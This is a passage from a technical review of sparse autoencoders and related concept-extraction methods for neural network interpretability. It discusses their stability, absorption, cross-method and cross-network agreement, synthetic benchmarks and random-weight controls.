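The unstable latents mostly responded to spelling. Typical descriptions were "the substring 'Tro' at the start of words" and words beginning with certain letters. Stable latents more often responded to phrases or grammatical roles, such as "so as to" and similar expressions of purpose. The word "substring" appeared in 39 per cent of descriptions of unstable latents and 11 per cent of descriptions of stable ones.

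To test how much the unstable latents matter, Gerasimov and colleagues set groups of latents to zero. They removed four unstable latents for every stable one because unstable latents are active less often. Removing the unstable latents barely reduced explained variance, and GPT-2's predictions worsened only slightly when the researchers fed the altered reconstruction back into the model. Removing a quarter as many stable latents did much more damage.

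This is reassuring for anyone who wants to describe most of what the layer does, but less so for someone looking for a particular rare concept. A latent that matters a great deal for a few inputs hardly affects an average over ordinary text. Song and colleagues also warn that a focus on consistency could lead researchers to overlook rare features, such as those for less widely used languages.

### Reproducible subspaces

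The unstable atoms differed between runs but tended to lie in the same part of activation space. Gerasimov and colleagues found the main directions along which one SAE's unstable atoms varied, and these directions also accounted well for the unstable atoms of other SAEs. They conclude that instability often arises because SAEs learn different atoms within a shared subspace.

An artificial example shows how this can happen. The dictionary had 100 atoms in 32 dimensions, of which 80 pointed in general directions and 20 lay in a single plane. TopK SAEs trained on combinations of these atoms recovered the first 80 almost perfectly in every run, but the atoms in the plane had a reappearance probability of only about 0.25. The SAEs could find the plane, but many different sets of atoms within it reconstruct the data about equally well.

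If real SAEs work like this, an atom that fails to reproduce is not necessarily noise. A realist can say that the network uses the whole subspace, and that the SAE has found it but divided it arbitrarily. This is a defense of the claim that SAEs detect something real in the network, but not of the list of individual concepts. The two dictionaries for the rectangle network also span the same plane, and the dispute was about whether the directions within it were width and height or their sum and difference.

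The subspace in GPT-2 is also much larger than a plane. Gerasimov and colleagues measured its effective rank, roughly the number of dimensions over which the atoms spread, at 59 to 65 per cent of the space's 768 dimensions, or about 450 to 500. A random subspace of that size would contain around 60 per cent of a random atom's squared length, so finding the same subspace twice is less impressive than finding the same plane twice. Gerasimov and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence does not prove every unstable latent arises this way.

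A shared subspace could cast doubt on the stable latents too. If a dictionary has many atoms in one region, any new atom there will be close to one of them, whether or not the two represent the same thing. For example, if 24 atoms are evenly spaced around a circle, every direction on the circle is within 7.5 degrees of one of them. Two SAEs that placed these atoms at different angles would still easily pass the 0.7 test.

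Lim and colleagues found that atoms in crowded regions were more likely to reappear, the opposite of what they had expected. Matched atoms in the most crowded tenth of the dictionary also had the most similar activations, with a median correlation of 0.95. Atoms that were close only by chance would not usually be active on the same words, so these matches are probably genuine.

### Splitting and absorption

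SAEs with dictionaries of different sizes can describe the same activations at different levels of detail. In feature splitting, one latent in a small SAE becomes several more specific latents in a larger one. For example, researchers at Anthropic found a latent in a small SAE for base64, a way of writing data as text. A larger SAE had three latents in its place, for letters in base64 text, digits in base64 text, and base64 text that encoded ordinary characters.

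Both descriptions can be accurate, so splitting is not necessarily a mistake. A researcher who notices the three latents can treat them as a group.

Absorption is harder to notice. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied an SAE for Gemma-2-2B with a latent that seemed to represent "starts with S". It was active on most words beginning with S but not on "short", where a latent for that specific word was active instead. The atom of the "short" latent contained a small component of the "starts with S" direction, and because this latent was strongly active, it supplied about as much of that direction as the general latent normally would.

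Chanin and colleagues confirmed that the model relied on this component. Switching off the "short" latent made the model much worse at naming the word's first letter. After they removed the "starts with S" component from the latent's atom, switching off the latent no longer had a significant effect.

This happens for the same reason that Dorrell's optimal dictionaries merge "dog" with "labrador". Every instance of "short" starts with S, so the SAE can use one fewer active latent by including "starts with S" in the atom for "short". Chanin and colleagues reproduced this with four known concepts at right angles to one another. When the concepts occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four perfectly. When the second concept could occur only with the first, the first latent stopped responding whenever the second concept was present, and the second atom became a mixture of the two.

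Absorption occurred in every language-model SAE tested, including hundreds of public ones, and there was more of it in wider and sparser SAEs. The measure used probably understates the problem, because it counts only cases where the general latent is completely inactive and a single other latent clearly takes over.

Enlarging a dictionary can alter a concept it already contained. A latent labelled "starts with S" in a small SAE may have a counterpart in a large one with the same label but more exceptions. Because the two atoms are nearly the same, comparing them would not reveal the change.

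### The search for canonical units

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, tested whether a sufficiently large SAE would find a canonical set of units. A canonical set, as they define it, is unique, complete and atomic, meaning that no unit can be divided into smaller ones.

Stitching tests completeness by moving latents from larger SAEs into smaller ones. If adding a latent reduces the reconstruction error, the latent is called novel because it carries information the small SAE lacked. If the error rises, the small SAE already represented much the same information and now counts it twice, so the latent has to replace its counterparts instead of joining them. Testing every combination would take too long, so the study treated a latent as novel if its similarity to every latent in the smaller SAE was below 0.7.

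In GPT-2 small, 657 of the 1,536 latents in one SAE were novel compared with an SAE that had 768. One of the novel latents was active on the phrase "make sure", and the closest latents in the smaller SAE had a similarity to it of only about 0.3. Leask and colleagues moved gradually from an SAE with 768 latents to one with 12,288 by adding novel latents and swapping the others, and the error fell on average at each stage.

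Small SAEs are therefore incomplete, but large ones may introduce another problem because they have more room for combined latents like the one for "French legal text". In Leask and colleagues' example, a network represents three colours and three shapes, and a larger SAE replaces six separate latents with nine for combinations such as "blue square", which are not atomic.

To look for such combinations in a real dictionary, they trained a second SAE on the atoms of the first. This meta-SAE had 2,304 atoms and used an average of about four to reconstruct each of the 49,152 original atoms. It broke the atom for Albert Einstein into parts for science and scientists, famous people, space and astronomy, German, electricity, and words starting with a capital E. As a check, they gave a language model descriptions of an atom's parts and asked it to pick the atom from five options. It was right 73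 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing.

Leask and colleagues conclude that no single dictionary size gives a complete set of atomic units, and that researchers should choose a size to suit the task. They remain unsure whether canonical units exist.

The argument against atomicity is weaker than the Einstein example suggests. The meta-SAE explained only 55 per cent of the variance in the original atoms, and the remainder could include something specific to Einstein. The meta-SAE is also trained to favour sparse descriptions, like any SAE, so its parts are not necessarily more fundamental than the atoms it divides. A network might well store Einstein near other scientists and still use "Einstein" as a single unit when recalling a date of birth. The meta-SAE does show that the original atoms share a lot of structure, which a flat list of 49,152 concepts would hide.

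Peng and colleagues found that about 70 per cent of the atoms in a small SAE had matches in every larger one, which suggests a fairly persistent core, at least in text-embedding models. But because of absorption, a latent may activate on different inputs even when its atom persists.

### Tying the atoms to the data

Some researchers have tried to make dictionaries more stable by restricting the atoms, as in Nelson and colleagues' identifiable SAE and Fel and colleagues' archetypal SAE. An ordinary SAE can place its atoms anywhere, but an archetypal SAE requires each atom to lie in the convex hull of the data. Every atom is therefore a weighted average of real activations, with non-negative weights that add up to 1.

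Averaging over hundreds of millions of activations would be impractical, so Fel and colleagues first used k-means to summarise them as 32,000 cluster centres. Each atom is a weighted average of these centres. If two of the centres were (2, 0) and (0, 2), weights of 0.75 and 0.25 would give the atom (1.5, 0.5). A relaxed version lets atoms move a short distance outside the convex hull of the centres, which improves the reconstruction.

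On DINOv2, the relaxed version raised the average similarity between runs from 0.54 for an ordinary TopK SAE to 0.93, and it explained almost as much of the variance (89.3 per cent, compared with 89.5). Two variants of NMF were about as stable but explained only 67 and 55 per cent.

The gain is large, but some of it may have little to do with finding the right concepts. Archetypal atoms point in much more similar directions than ordinary atoms do. A single direction accounts for about 17 per cent of their total squared length, compared with 0.7 per cent for TopK, so even unrelated archetypal dictionaries would score above the usual chance level. The published code also starts each atom at one of the cluster centres, so two runs that use the same centres in the same order begin with identical dictionaries. A fair control would compare archetypal dictionaries started from different centres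 and measure how similar they were before training.

Fel and colleagues offer evidence besides stability. They measured how closely the atoms aligned with the directions that image classifiers use to choose between classes. For the classifier ConvNeXt, with a dictionary of 32,000 atoms, average alignment was 0.17 for TopK and 0.56 for the relaxed archetypal SAE. It is less clear whether the method works for language models, because Gerasimov and colleagues tried it on text activations and could not get competitive reconstructions.

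### Stable but wrong

Stability is necessary for recovering one correct list of concepts, but an unstable dictionary may still contain all of them. Song and colleagues trained SAEs with 160 latents on artificial data made from 80 known directions. The average similarity between the true directions and their best one-to-one matches was 0.95, but the similarity between runs was only 0.77. Each SAE recovered nearly all the true directions, but the spare latents differed between runs.

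A method can also be stable without learning anything about the network. A program that ignored the activations and always printed the same list of directions would be perfectly stable. But when Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, most of the stability disappeared, so the stable latents in the trained model must reflect something it learned. They still may not divide what it learned in the way the network does.

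Absorption is an error that can recur every time an SAE is retrained. Chanin and colleagues proved that it lowers the SAE's loss when one concept always implies another, so better optimisation would not remove it and might make separate runs agree on it more closely. Someone who retrained the SAE and found the same "starts with S" latent, with the same exceptions, could easily mistake the agreement for evidence that the latent is correct.

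Efforts to increase stability could make absorption worse. Gerasimov and colleagues found that making SAEs sparser, by reducing K from 80 to 32, raised the share of stable latents from 50 to 62 per cent, but Chanin and colleagues found more absorption in sparser SAEs. They studied different models, so the two effects may not occur together. If they do, a researcher who chose K for stability alone might get latents that reappear more reliably but track their concepts less well.

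## Whether different methods and different networks give the same concepts

If an SAE makes the same mistake every time it is retrained, comparing the retrained versions will not reveal it, but comparing the SAE with a method that does not make that mistake can.

### The argument from agreement

Philosophers of science call a result robust if several independent methods lead to it. William Wimsatt argued that such results deserve more trust because unrelated methods are unlikely to go wrong in the same way. A standard example is the physicist Jean Perrin's case for atoms. Perrin collected estimates of the number of molecules in a mole from phenomena as different as the jiggling of particles in a liquid and the blue of the sky. The estimates roughly agreed, which would have been a strange coincidence if molecules did not exist.

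Agreement between two methods is weaker evidence that a concept is real if the methods are not independent. Suppose each method reports a concept with probability 0.8 if the network has it and 0.2 if it doesn't. One report multiplies the odds that the concept is real by 0.8/0.2 = 4. A report from a second, independent method multiplies them by 4 again, for a total of 16. But if both methods have the same bias, so that the second always repeats the first, the total stays at 4. Most pairs of extraction methods probably fall somewhere in between.

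### How independent the methods are

K-means, PCA, NMF and SAEs all minimise squared reconstruction error, and some are related even more closely. Fel and colleagues' 2023 comparison points out that NMF with an added orthogonality constraint is equivalent to k-means. *Position* (2025), a paper on what SAEs are good for, notes that PCA minimises the reconstruction loss of an autoencoder whose encoder and decoder are both linear. *A Concept-Based Explainability Framework for Large Multimodal Models* (Parekh, Khayatan and colleagues, 2024) uses a relaxed NMF that penalises the sum of the coefficients and limits the length of the atoms. Its loss is almost exactly the original SAE loss without the encoder, so if this method and an SAE found the same concepts, that would mainly show that the encoder had not made the results worse.

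Unlike PCA, ICA looks for directions along which the activations are as non-Gaussian as possible. However, the usual algorithm, FastICA, first uses PCA to rescale the data. *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) notes that k ICA components therefore span the same subspace as the first k principal components, so the two methods can differ only in their axes within that subspace.

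ICA and SAEs both favour non-Gaussian directions. A sparse concept is absent from most inputs and strong in a few, so the activations along its direction are far from Gaussian. *ICA Lens* (Liu and Han, 2026) found that the atoms of public SAEs were substantially more non-Gaussian than random directions, although the SAEs weren't trained for this. Agreement between ICA and an SAE is still better evidence than agreement between two methods that minimise the same error.

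The results still depend on the data. Researchers usually compare methods on the same activations, so a coincidence in the sample, such as two concepts that always occur together, can cause the same error in every method.

### Three descriptions of a Reddit forum

One of the more favourable comparisons comes from *Three Years of r/ChatGPT*, in which Dai, Garcia and colleagues (2026) analysed 137,154 posts from the Reddit forum. They used an OpenAI model to turn each post into an embedding, a single vector representing the whole text, and trained a TopK SAE on the embeddings with 128 latents, four of them active per post. To check that their findings did not depend on the SAE, they also ran k-means with 128 clusters and PCA with 64 components, counting the positive and negative sides of each component as separate features.

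They compared features by activity rather than direction, computing the cosine similarity between each pair's activations across all posts. They then shuffled the activations among the posts to see what similarities would arise by chance, and linked the pairs that scored above a threshold set from the shuffled data. A feature linked to several others counted as a split, and several features linked to one counted as a merge. When the links were many-to-many, they first picked out the best one-to-one pairs.

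| Compared with the SAE | One-to-one matches | SAE features in splits or merges | Other method's features in splits or merges | Only in the SAE | Only in the other method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k-means | 83 | 39 | 35 | 6 | 10 |
| PCA | 76 | 42 | 44 | 10 | 8 |

About 65 per cent of the SAE's features had a one-to-one match in k-means, and 59 per cent had one in PCA. Features important to the study, such as the use of ChatGPT for therapy, appeared with all three methods. Dai and colleagues conclude that their analysis reflects stable structure in the data set and is not specific to SAEs.

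That is a reasonable conclusion about the posts, but a link shows only that two features overlap more than chance would predict. Suppose two features are each active on 3 per cent of posts, always with the same strength. After shuffling, their similarity would be about 0.03. If a third of each feature's posts also activated the other, their similarity would be 0.33, far above the chance level, even though the remaining two thirds would activate only one of them.

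Embeddings of short texts may also be an easy case. A typical post is about one or two topics, and embedding models are built to give texts with similar meanings similar vectors. The main topics therefore form clusters, account for much of the variance and make good sparse atoms, so all three methods can be expected to find them. An SAE with only four active latents is also fairly close to clustering. These embeddings normally have more than a thousand dimensions, so a comparison using 128 features does not test what happens when concepts outnumber dimensions. Activations from the middle of a language model are a harder case because they may encode spelling, grammar and position in the text as well as topic.

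### ICA and SAEs inside language models

Liu and Han made this harder kind of comparison. They ran ICA on a million activations from each layer of three language models, then looked for the atom closest to each component in a public SAE for the same layer. The table gives the absolute cosine similarities for the worst, middle and best matches in a random sample of components they had inspected by hand.

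| Model | Lowest | Median | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.10 | 0.44 | 0.75 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.09 | 0.43 | 0.73 |
| Qwen 3.5 2B | 0.08 | 0.42 | 0.68 |

The typical match is well above chance for random directions, but a similarity of 0.44 means that only 19 per cent of one direction's squared length lies along the other. None of the sampled Qwen components would have a match under the 0.7 threshold common in studies of retraining.

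Liu and Han also checked whether the closest latent was active on the input where the ICA component was strongest. It was inactive in all three of the worst matches and active in the other six examples. Even when the directions were related, ICA components often stayed active across a range of related words, while SAE latents were more often active on particular ones. One ICA component in GPT-2 became active at "bank" and stayed active near "deposit", "check", "withdraw" and "cash". A broad financial component and a set of narrower latents could both accurately describe the same activations.

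Neither set clearly performs better. When Liu and Han trained probes on a few ICA components or SAE latents at a time, ICA was competitive with the public SAEs at predicting labelled properties of texts. Two dictionaries that overlap only partly can therefore be about equally useful, which casts doubt on the idea that usefulness identifies a single correct list of concepts.

Comparing features by the labels that people or language models give them would be less reliable than comparing their directions. In Gemma, one ICA component labelled "female-centered narrative" had a similarity of 0.73 to an SAE latent with the public label "positive affirmations and encouragement". The latent's activation was 99.5 on a test sentence about a woman who was passionate about books, travel and beauty, 77 on the same sentence about a man, and 40.75 on a sentence about a man who was passionate about cars and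 football. The two labels made the features look unrelated, and the SAE latent's label was probably wrong.

### Rankings that change with the test

Many comparisons score each method separately and do not measure whether the methods find the same concepts. In 2023, Fel and colleagues found that PCA, NMF and k-means ranked in the same order on reconstruction error and sparsity in ResNet50 and two other image classifiers. They also extracted concepts from different subsets of 1,000 images, paired the concepts and measured the distance between them, with 0 meaning perfect stability. K-means scored between 0.04 and 0.08, NMF between 0.14 and 0.17, and PCA between 0.38 and 0.43.

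PCA reconstructed activations best but was the least stable. This is unsurprising, because a small change in the sample can rotate two principal components that have nearly equal variance. K-means is stable partly because it discards the differences within each cluster.

A test of usefulness ranked the methods differently again. In *ConSim*, Poché, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) gave a language model explanations of a text classifier's decisions based on the extracted concepts, then asked it to predict what the classifier would do with new texts. NMF helped most overall. Singular value decomposition, a close relative of PCA, did better on several standard metrics but gave less useful concepts. However, this is evidence about what helps a reader, who may find a simplified account easier to use than the network's own variables.

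### Concepts that do not add up

A method can also sort inputs correctly by each concept but fail when concepts are combined. Suppose an image network encodes colour on one axis and shape on another, with a red sphere at (1, 1), a blue sphere at (−1, 1), a red cube at (1, −1) and a blue cube at (−1, −1). The correct directions are (1, 0) for red and (0, 1) for sphere. Suppose a method instead returns the directions (1, 0.9) for red and (−0.9, 1) for sphere.

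| Object | Red: (1, 0.9) | Sphere: (−0.9, 1) | Sum of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red sphere | 1.9 | 0.1 | 2.0 |
| Blue sphere | −0.1 | 1.9 | 1.8 |
| Red cube | 0.1 | −1.9 | −1.8 |
| Blue cube | −1.9 | −0.1 | −2.0 |

Each direction classifies all four objects correctly, giving positive scores to objects that have the property and negative scores to the rest. But the sum of the directions, which should pick out the red sphere, gives the blue sphere almost the same score. With the right directions, the sum would be 2 for the red sphere and 0 for the blue one.

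Stein, Naik and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Compositionality in Concept Learning*, found this problem in practice. They used the image network CLIP to embed artificial pictures of single objects, which came in three shapes and three colours, and photographs of birds labelled by colour and size. They used the average embedding of all the pictures of red objects as a stand-in for the true direction of "red". They then trained linear models to predict combinations such as "red sphere" from the scores for the separate concepts.

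In the first two columns of the table, a score of 1 would mean perfect prediction. The last column gives the average cosine similarity between a method's directions and the labelled averages.

| Directions from | Combinations: objects | Combinations: birds | Similarity to averages: objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled averages | 1.000 | 0.808 | – |
| PCA | 0.981 | 0.663 | 0.580 |
| Dictionary learning | 0.891 | 0.650 | 0.745 |
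| k-means | 0.834 | 0.651 | 0.728 |
| Relaxed NMF | 0.780 | 0.629 | 0.732 |
| Random | 0.568 | 0.445 | 0.059 |

NMF detected individual concepts well in the object pictures. Its score for telling pictures with a concept from pictures without it averaged 0.907, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. But it was the worst of the four standard methods at combinations of concepts. PCA was the best at combinations, although its directions were the least similar to the labelled averages.

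Stein and colleagues also designed a method that looks for one whole attribute at a time, such as colour. It finds a subspace in which the data form clear clusters, removes it and searches the rest, so the subspaces for different attributes are always at right angles. On the object pictures, it matched the labelled averages almost exactly (similarity 0.992) and predicted combinations perfectly. But on the birds it scored 0.648 for combinations, slightly below PCA. The method works very well where its assumption holds. However, the labelled averages represent human categories, and the test does not show that CLIP computes with them.

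The result is also relevant to the Reddit comparison. In the example with spheres and cubes, matching features by which objects activate them would pair the skewed "red" with the correct "red". Agreement about which inputs have a concept is therefore weaker than agreement about the concept's direction.

### Descriptions in words

An activation oracle avoids most of the assumptions that dictionary methods share. It is a language model trained to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them in ordinary language, such as "Is this a positive sentiment?" It has no fixed list of concepts, and it isn't trained to reconstruct activations from a few dictionary atoms.

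Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, insert an activation v into the oracle by adding it to the oracle's own activation h at a placeholder word:

h′ = h + ‖h‖ × v/‖v‖

The scaling gives every inserted vector the same length as h, so the oracle receives the direction of v but not its original length. The oracles' training data contained about a million examples, which included questions about a model's instructions, yes-or-no questions about texts, and tasks of predicting the words before or after the activation.

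One test used models that other researchers had trained to hint at a secret word without stating it. The oracle named the word 21 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for the best earlier method that looked inside the model. On another task involving hidden instructions, it scored 59 per cent against 52. These tests are informative because the input text never stated the secret. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) points out that in more ordinary cases, an oracle might reconstruct the surrounding text from the activation and answer from that. It could then describe a contract as legal whether or not the network had a concept of "legal".

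Karvonen and colleagues' main evaluations compare success at tasks, so they don't show whether an oracle and an SAE would attribute the same concepts to the same activation. A direct comparison could ask the oracle about properties that the text does not reveal and check its answers against SAE latents and linear probes on the same activations. The oracle should not be trained on SAE labels, as some earlier decoders were, because that training would partly explain its agreement with the SAE.

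### Agreement across networks

If networks with different designs and training learn the same concepts, those concepts are less likely to be accidents of one network. Each network has its own activation space, so researchers cannot directly compare directions across networks. Instead, they compare which inputs activate a concept, or train one method on several networks together.

*Universal Sparse Autoencoders* (Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues, 2025) took the second approach with three image networks. DINOv2 learned from unlabelled images, SigLIP from images paired with text, and ViT from labelled images. The universal SAE has 6,144 shared latents and a separate encoder and decoder for each network. At each training step, one randomly chosen network's activations go through its encoder, and the resulting code has to reconstruct the activations of all three networks for the same images.

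More than 1,000 latents were active about equally often in all three networks. For the roughly 100 latents that contributed most to reconstruction, 50 to 80 per cent of activations occurred in all three networks at once. The shared latents included colours, curves and dog faces. Others, such as those for lines converging towards a vanishing point, were active only for DINOv2, so the joint method did not make every concept universal.

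To see whether the universal concepts also appeared without joint training, Thasarathan and colleagues trained an ordinary SAE on each network and matched its atoms one-to-one with the universal ones. They found matches with a similarity above 0.5 for 23 per cent of the concepts in SigLIP, 26 per cent in DINOv2 and 38 per cent in ViT. They interpret the low overlap as a sign that joint training discovers concepts that may not emerge in separate SAEs. But variation between training runs may explain much of the low overlap, since TopK SAEs trained on DINOv2 also differ considerably from seed to seed. Matching each ordinary SAE with one retrained from a different seed would show how much overlap to expect.

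The joint objective favours shared concepts, as Thasarathan and colleagues acknowledge. A latent that helps to reconstruct activations from all three networks lowers the loss more than one that helps with a single network. Training also pushes the encoders to give the same image similar codes, because every code must work for every decoder. Some of the simultaneous activity therefore results from training the SAE.

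Dravid and colleagues' earlier method for finding "Rosetta neurons" avoids this bias. It matches neurons in different networks that activate on the same regions of images, without training a shared dictionary. However, two networks with 10,000 neurons each have 100 million pairs to compare, and some will match by accident on a limited set of images, so the matches need checking on new ones.

Shared activity can also come from the images. Blue sky differs from green grass in the pixels, and even a network with random weights will usually preserve some of that difference. A "blue" latent could therefore appear in every network even if none of them had learned the concept. Thasarathan and colleagues compared their matches with random vectors that had the same mean and variance as each dictionary. This rules out chance resemblance between directions, but the matches could still come from the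 images or the joint objective.

Two further controls would separate these explanations. The first is to run the whole joint procedure on untrained copies of the networks with the same images. This removes everything the networks learned but keeps the influence of the images, the network designs and the joint objective, so any concepts that still appear to be shared cannot be evidence of learning. The second is to train a separate SAE on each network and match the latents by their activity on new images. This removes the joint objective but keeps the influence of the images. If shared concepts appear in this second test with trained networks but not with untrained ones, the networks probably learned them in common.

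## Tests with known concepts and with random controls

In a random control, a researcher replaces part of a network, or part of an extraction method, with random numbers and checks whether the scores fall. An untrained network is one example. If the scores don't fall, they cannot depend much on what the random numbers replaced. In another kind of test, the researcher generates artificial activations from a list of known concepts, runs the method on them, and counts how many of the concepts it recovers.

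### Recovering 3,200 known concepts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues used both designs in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. For the test with known concepts, they drew 3,200 random directions in a space of 100 dimensions. Each artificial activation was the sum of about 20 of these directions, each multiplied by its own random positive strength. They trained four types of SAE, each with 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active latents per input. The size and sparsity of the SAEs matched the data, which can't be arranged for a real network. A concept counted as recovered if some atom had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it.

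In the first version of the test, all 3,200 concepts were equally common. TopK recovered 99.9 per cent of them. BatchTopK recovered 3, and JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs recovered almost none, even though these three types explained about 67 per cent of the variance.

This is a hard problem. With so many random directions in 100 dimensions, a typical concept has a cosine similarity of about 0.35 to its nearest neighbour. Even if the directions were spaced as evenly as possible, the guarantee based on mutual coherence would cover at most five active concepts, not 20. TopK's success means that the data contained enough information to identify the concepts, so the other three types failed because of their design or training. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK's strict limit on every input leaves fewer alternative solutions for training to reach.

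In the second version, some concepts were present in about 6 per cent of activations and others in 3 per million. Each of the four types explained 71 per cent of the variance. TopK recovered 43 per cent of the concepts, and the other three types recovered 7 to 9 per cent, nearly all of them among the most common.

An SAE can miss over 90 per cent of concepts and still score well because, in the test's distribution, the most common 8 per cent of concepts account for about 55 per cent of all occurrences. TopK did not reconstruct the data much better than the others, even though the most common 43 per cent of concepts account for nearly 99 per cent of occurrences. Its encoder probably failed to pick the right atoms even when the dictionary contained them, as Nelson and colleagues found with some of their SAEs.

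### Correlated concepts and hierarchies

The concepts in that test occurred independently of one another, whereas concepts like "French" and "Paris" tend to occur together. *SynthSAEBench*, by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, adds correlations and hierarchies. It has 16,384 concepts in 768 dimensions, with about 34 present in each activation. It arranges 10,880 of the concepts in 128 trees, each with three levels below the root and four children per parent. A child can be present only if its parent is, and two children of the same parent never occur together, just as an animal can't be both a dog and a bird.

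The recommended SAE has only 4,096 latents, on the reasoning that real SAEs also have fewer latents than a language model has concepts. Two scores measure its success. The first is the average cosine similarity between atoms and true directions, paired one-to-one. The second is the F1 score of each latent as a detector of its best-matching concept.

No SAE came close to a perfect score. Matryoshka SAEs did best on both measures, with an F1 of about 0.88, although they reconstructed the activations relatively poorly. Linear probes trained with labels reached 0.97 on the 4,096 most common concepts, so most of the information could be extracted linearly. When allowed more active latents, the SAEs missed fewer occurrences of a concept but produced more false alarms.

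Matching Pursuit SAEs gave the best reconstructions but did badly on both measures of recovery. An ordinary encoder scores all the latents at once, whereas Matching Pursuit picks the atom that best fits the activation, subtracts its contribution, and repeats this on the remainder. This should help with overlapping atoms, because each choice takes account of the earlier ones.

Matching Pursuit can also go wrong at the first step. In the earlier example with atoms (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), the activation (3, 5) might really consist of 3 of the first concept and 5 of the second. Matching Pursuit first chooses 5.8 of the third atom, because that atom fits best, which leaves (−0.48, 0.36). It then adds 0.36 of the second atom. The squared error is 0.23, less than 1 per cent of the activation's squared length, but the code contains none of the first concept and almost none of the second.

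Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested whether overlap between concepts causes this problem by reducing the number of dimensions from 1,536 to 256 while keeping the number of concepts fixed. As the overlap grew, the other SAEs explained less of the variance. Matching Pursuit explained more, but its recovery of the concepts got worse. A better search for codes therefore helps only if the dictionary is already roughly right, as it was for the iterative algorithms that were given the true dictionary. When an SAE learns its dictionary at the same time, a more powerful encoder may just make it easier to fit the data with the wrong atoms.

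### What success on artificial data would show

In both tests, activations are sparse sums of fixed directions, the structure that SAEs assume. Recovering every concept would have shown that an SAE can handle the amount of overlap, correlation and hierarchy that the researchers put in, but not that activations in real networks are also sparse sums of fixed directions. If a network arranges the days of the week in a circle, the same SAE could still divide the circle into seven separate atoms.

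Failure is more informative. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that an SAE that fails on data built to satisfy its assumptions has little hope of working on a language model. They conclude that the problem lies in the SAEs and their training, not in the hypothesis that concepts are represented linearly. The first half of this conclusion seems right, but the second does not follow, because SAEs could be poor at finding linear concepts and real concepts could also be nonlinear.

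It also matters whether the artificial problem is harder than the real one. *SynthSAEBench* estimates that its concepts overlap about as much as a billion random directions would in a network the size of Gemma-2-2B. Nobody knows how many concepts Gemma has, how often they occur together, or how deep their hierarchies go. The paper acknowledges this and adds that real networks may have properties that nobody has thought to include.

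Their best evidence that the results carry over to language models is that the benchmark reproduces several patterns already seen there: Matryoshka SAEs do well on tests of individual latents despite poor reconstruction, Matching Pursuit SAEs do the reverse, and SAEs detect concepts less well than supervised probes. However, the ranking of designs is not very robust even on the same artificial data. When Korznikov and colleagues ran their own four SAEs on the benchmark with 100 active latents, the average similarity between true concepts and their closest atoms was 0.83 for TopK and only 0.38 for Matryoshka, the lowest of the four. They used different training settings and a slightly different measure, so the two results don't contradict each other outright, but they would lead a researcher to opposite choices about whether to use a Matryoshka SAE.

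Artificial data could also help test the hypothesis itself. *SynthSAEBench* proposes, as future work, generating one data set from fixed directions and another from curves and surfaces, then seeing which one makes SAEs behave more as they do on language models.

### SAEs with frozen random parts

For real activations there is no list of concepts to count, so Korznikov and colleagues used random controls instead. They trained SAEs with 73,728 latents on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, along with three restricted versions:

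- In the frozen decoder, the atoms are random directions that never change, and only the encoder learns.
- In the soft-frozen decoder, the atoms start out random and can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction.
- In the frozen encoder, the encoder's weights W are random and never change, so training can adjust only the atoms and the thresholds at which latents become active.

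If the usual scores measured whether an SAE had learned the right concepts, the fully trained SAE should easily beat all three. The paper's summary gives four comparisons in which it does not.

| Measure | Random control | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Interpretability | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Probing | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Causal editing | 0.73 | 0.72 |

In the interpretability test, one language model describes a latent from texts that activate it strongly, and another uses the description to predict which of 100 new texts activate the latent. Half of them do, so guessing would score 0.5. Probing takes the single latent that best separates two groups of texts, such as positive and negative reviews, and measures how accurately it classifies new texts. Causal editing tests whether changing some latents can alter one fact about a city, such as its country, without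 altering others.

The summary makes the controls look stronger than they are because it takes different scores from different controls. The probing score comes from the frozen decoder, while the explained variance and editing scores come from the soft-frozen one. The next table gives results for BatchTopK SAEs, averaged over three runs, including probing with five latents instead of one.

| SAE | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Editing |
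|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

No control matches the trained SAE on every measure. The soft-frozen decoder matches it on editing but is clearly worse at probing with five latents, and the two fully frozen controls are much worse at reconstruction and editing. The soft-frozen latents scored nearly as well as the trained ones on interpretability, but only about 30 per cent of latents scored above 0.7 when the encoder was frozen.

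Korznikov and colleagues also ran significance tests on results from two layers of Gemma-2-2B and one layer of Llama-3-8B. The trained SAEs were significantly better than the controls on explained variance in all 30 comparisons, on probing in 21 of 30 and on editing in 20 of 30. For most of the results, it is therefore too strong to say that the controls "match" the trained SAEs.

The editing test is also nearly useless for comparing SAEs on two of the three layers. Its score averages success at changing the chosen fact with success at leaving the others alone, so an edit that does nothing should score about 0.5. On Llama, one frozen control explained none of the variance and classified texts no better than chance, but it still scored 0.485 for editing, compared with 0.527 for the trained SAE.

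### How random the soft-frozen atoms are

The soft-frozen decoder produced the most surprising results, but its atoms are only partly random. Let r be an atom's random starting direction and t any direction at right angles to it. The atom

0.8r + 0.6t

has length 1 and a cosine similarity of exactly 0.8 with r, so the rule allows it. Its cosine similarity with t is 0.6. Training can therefore turn every atom a considerable way towards a direction that had nothing to do with its starting point.

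An SAE with 73,728 atoms can do a little better than this. Among that many random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, the closest to any given concept has a similarity of about 0.1 to it. An atom that starts there can reach 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.995, or about 0.68, just short of the 0.7 that counts as a match in studies of retraining.

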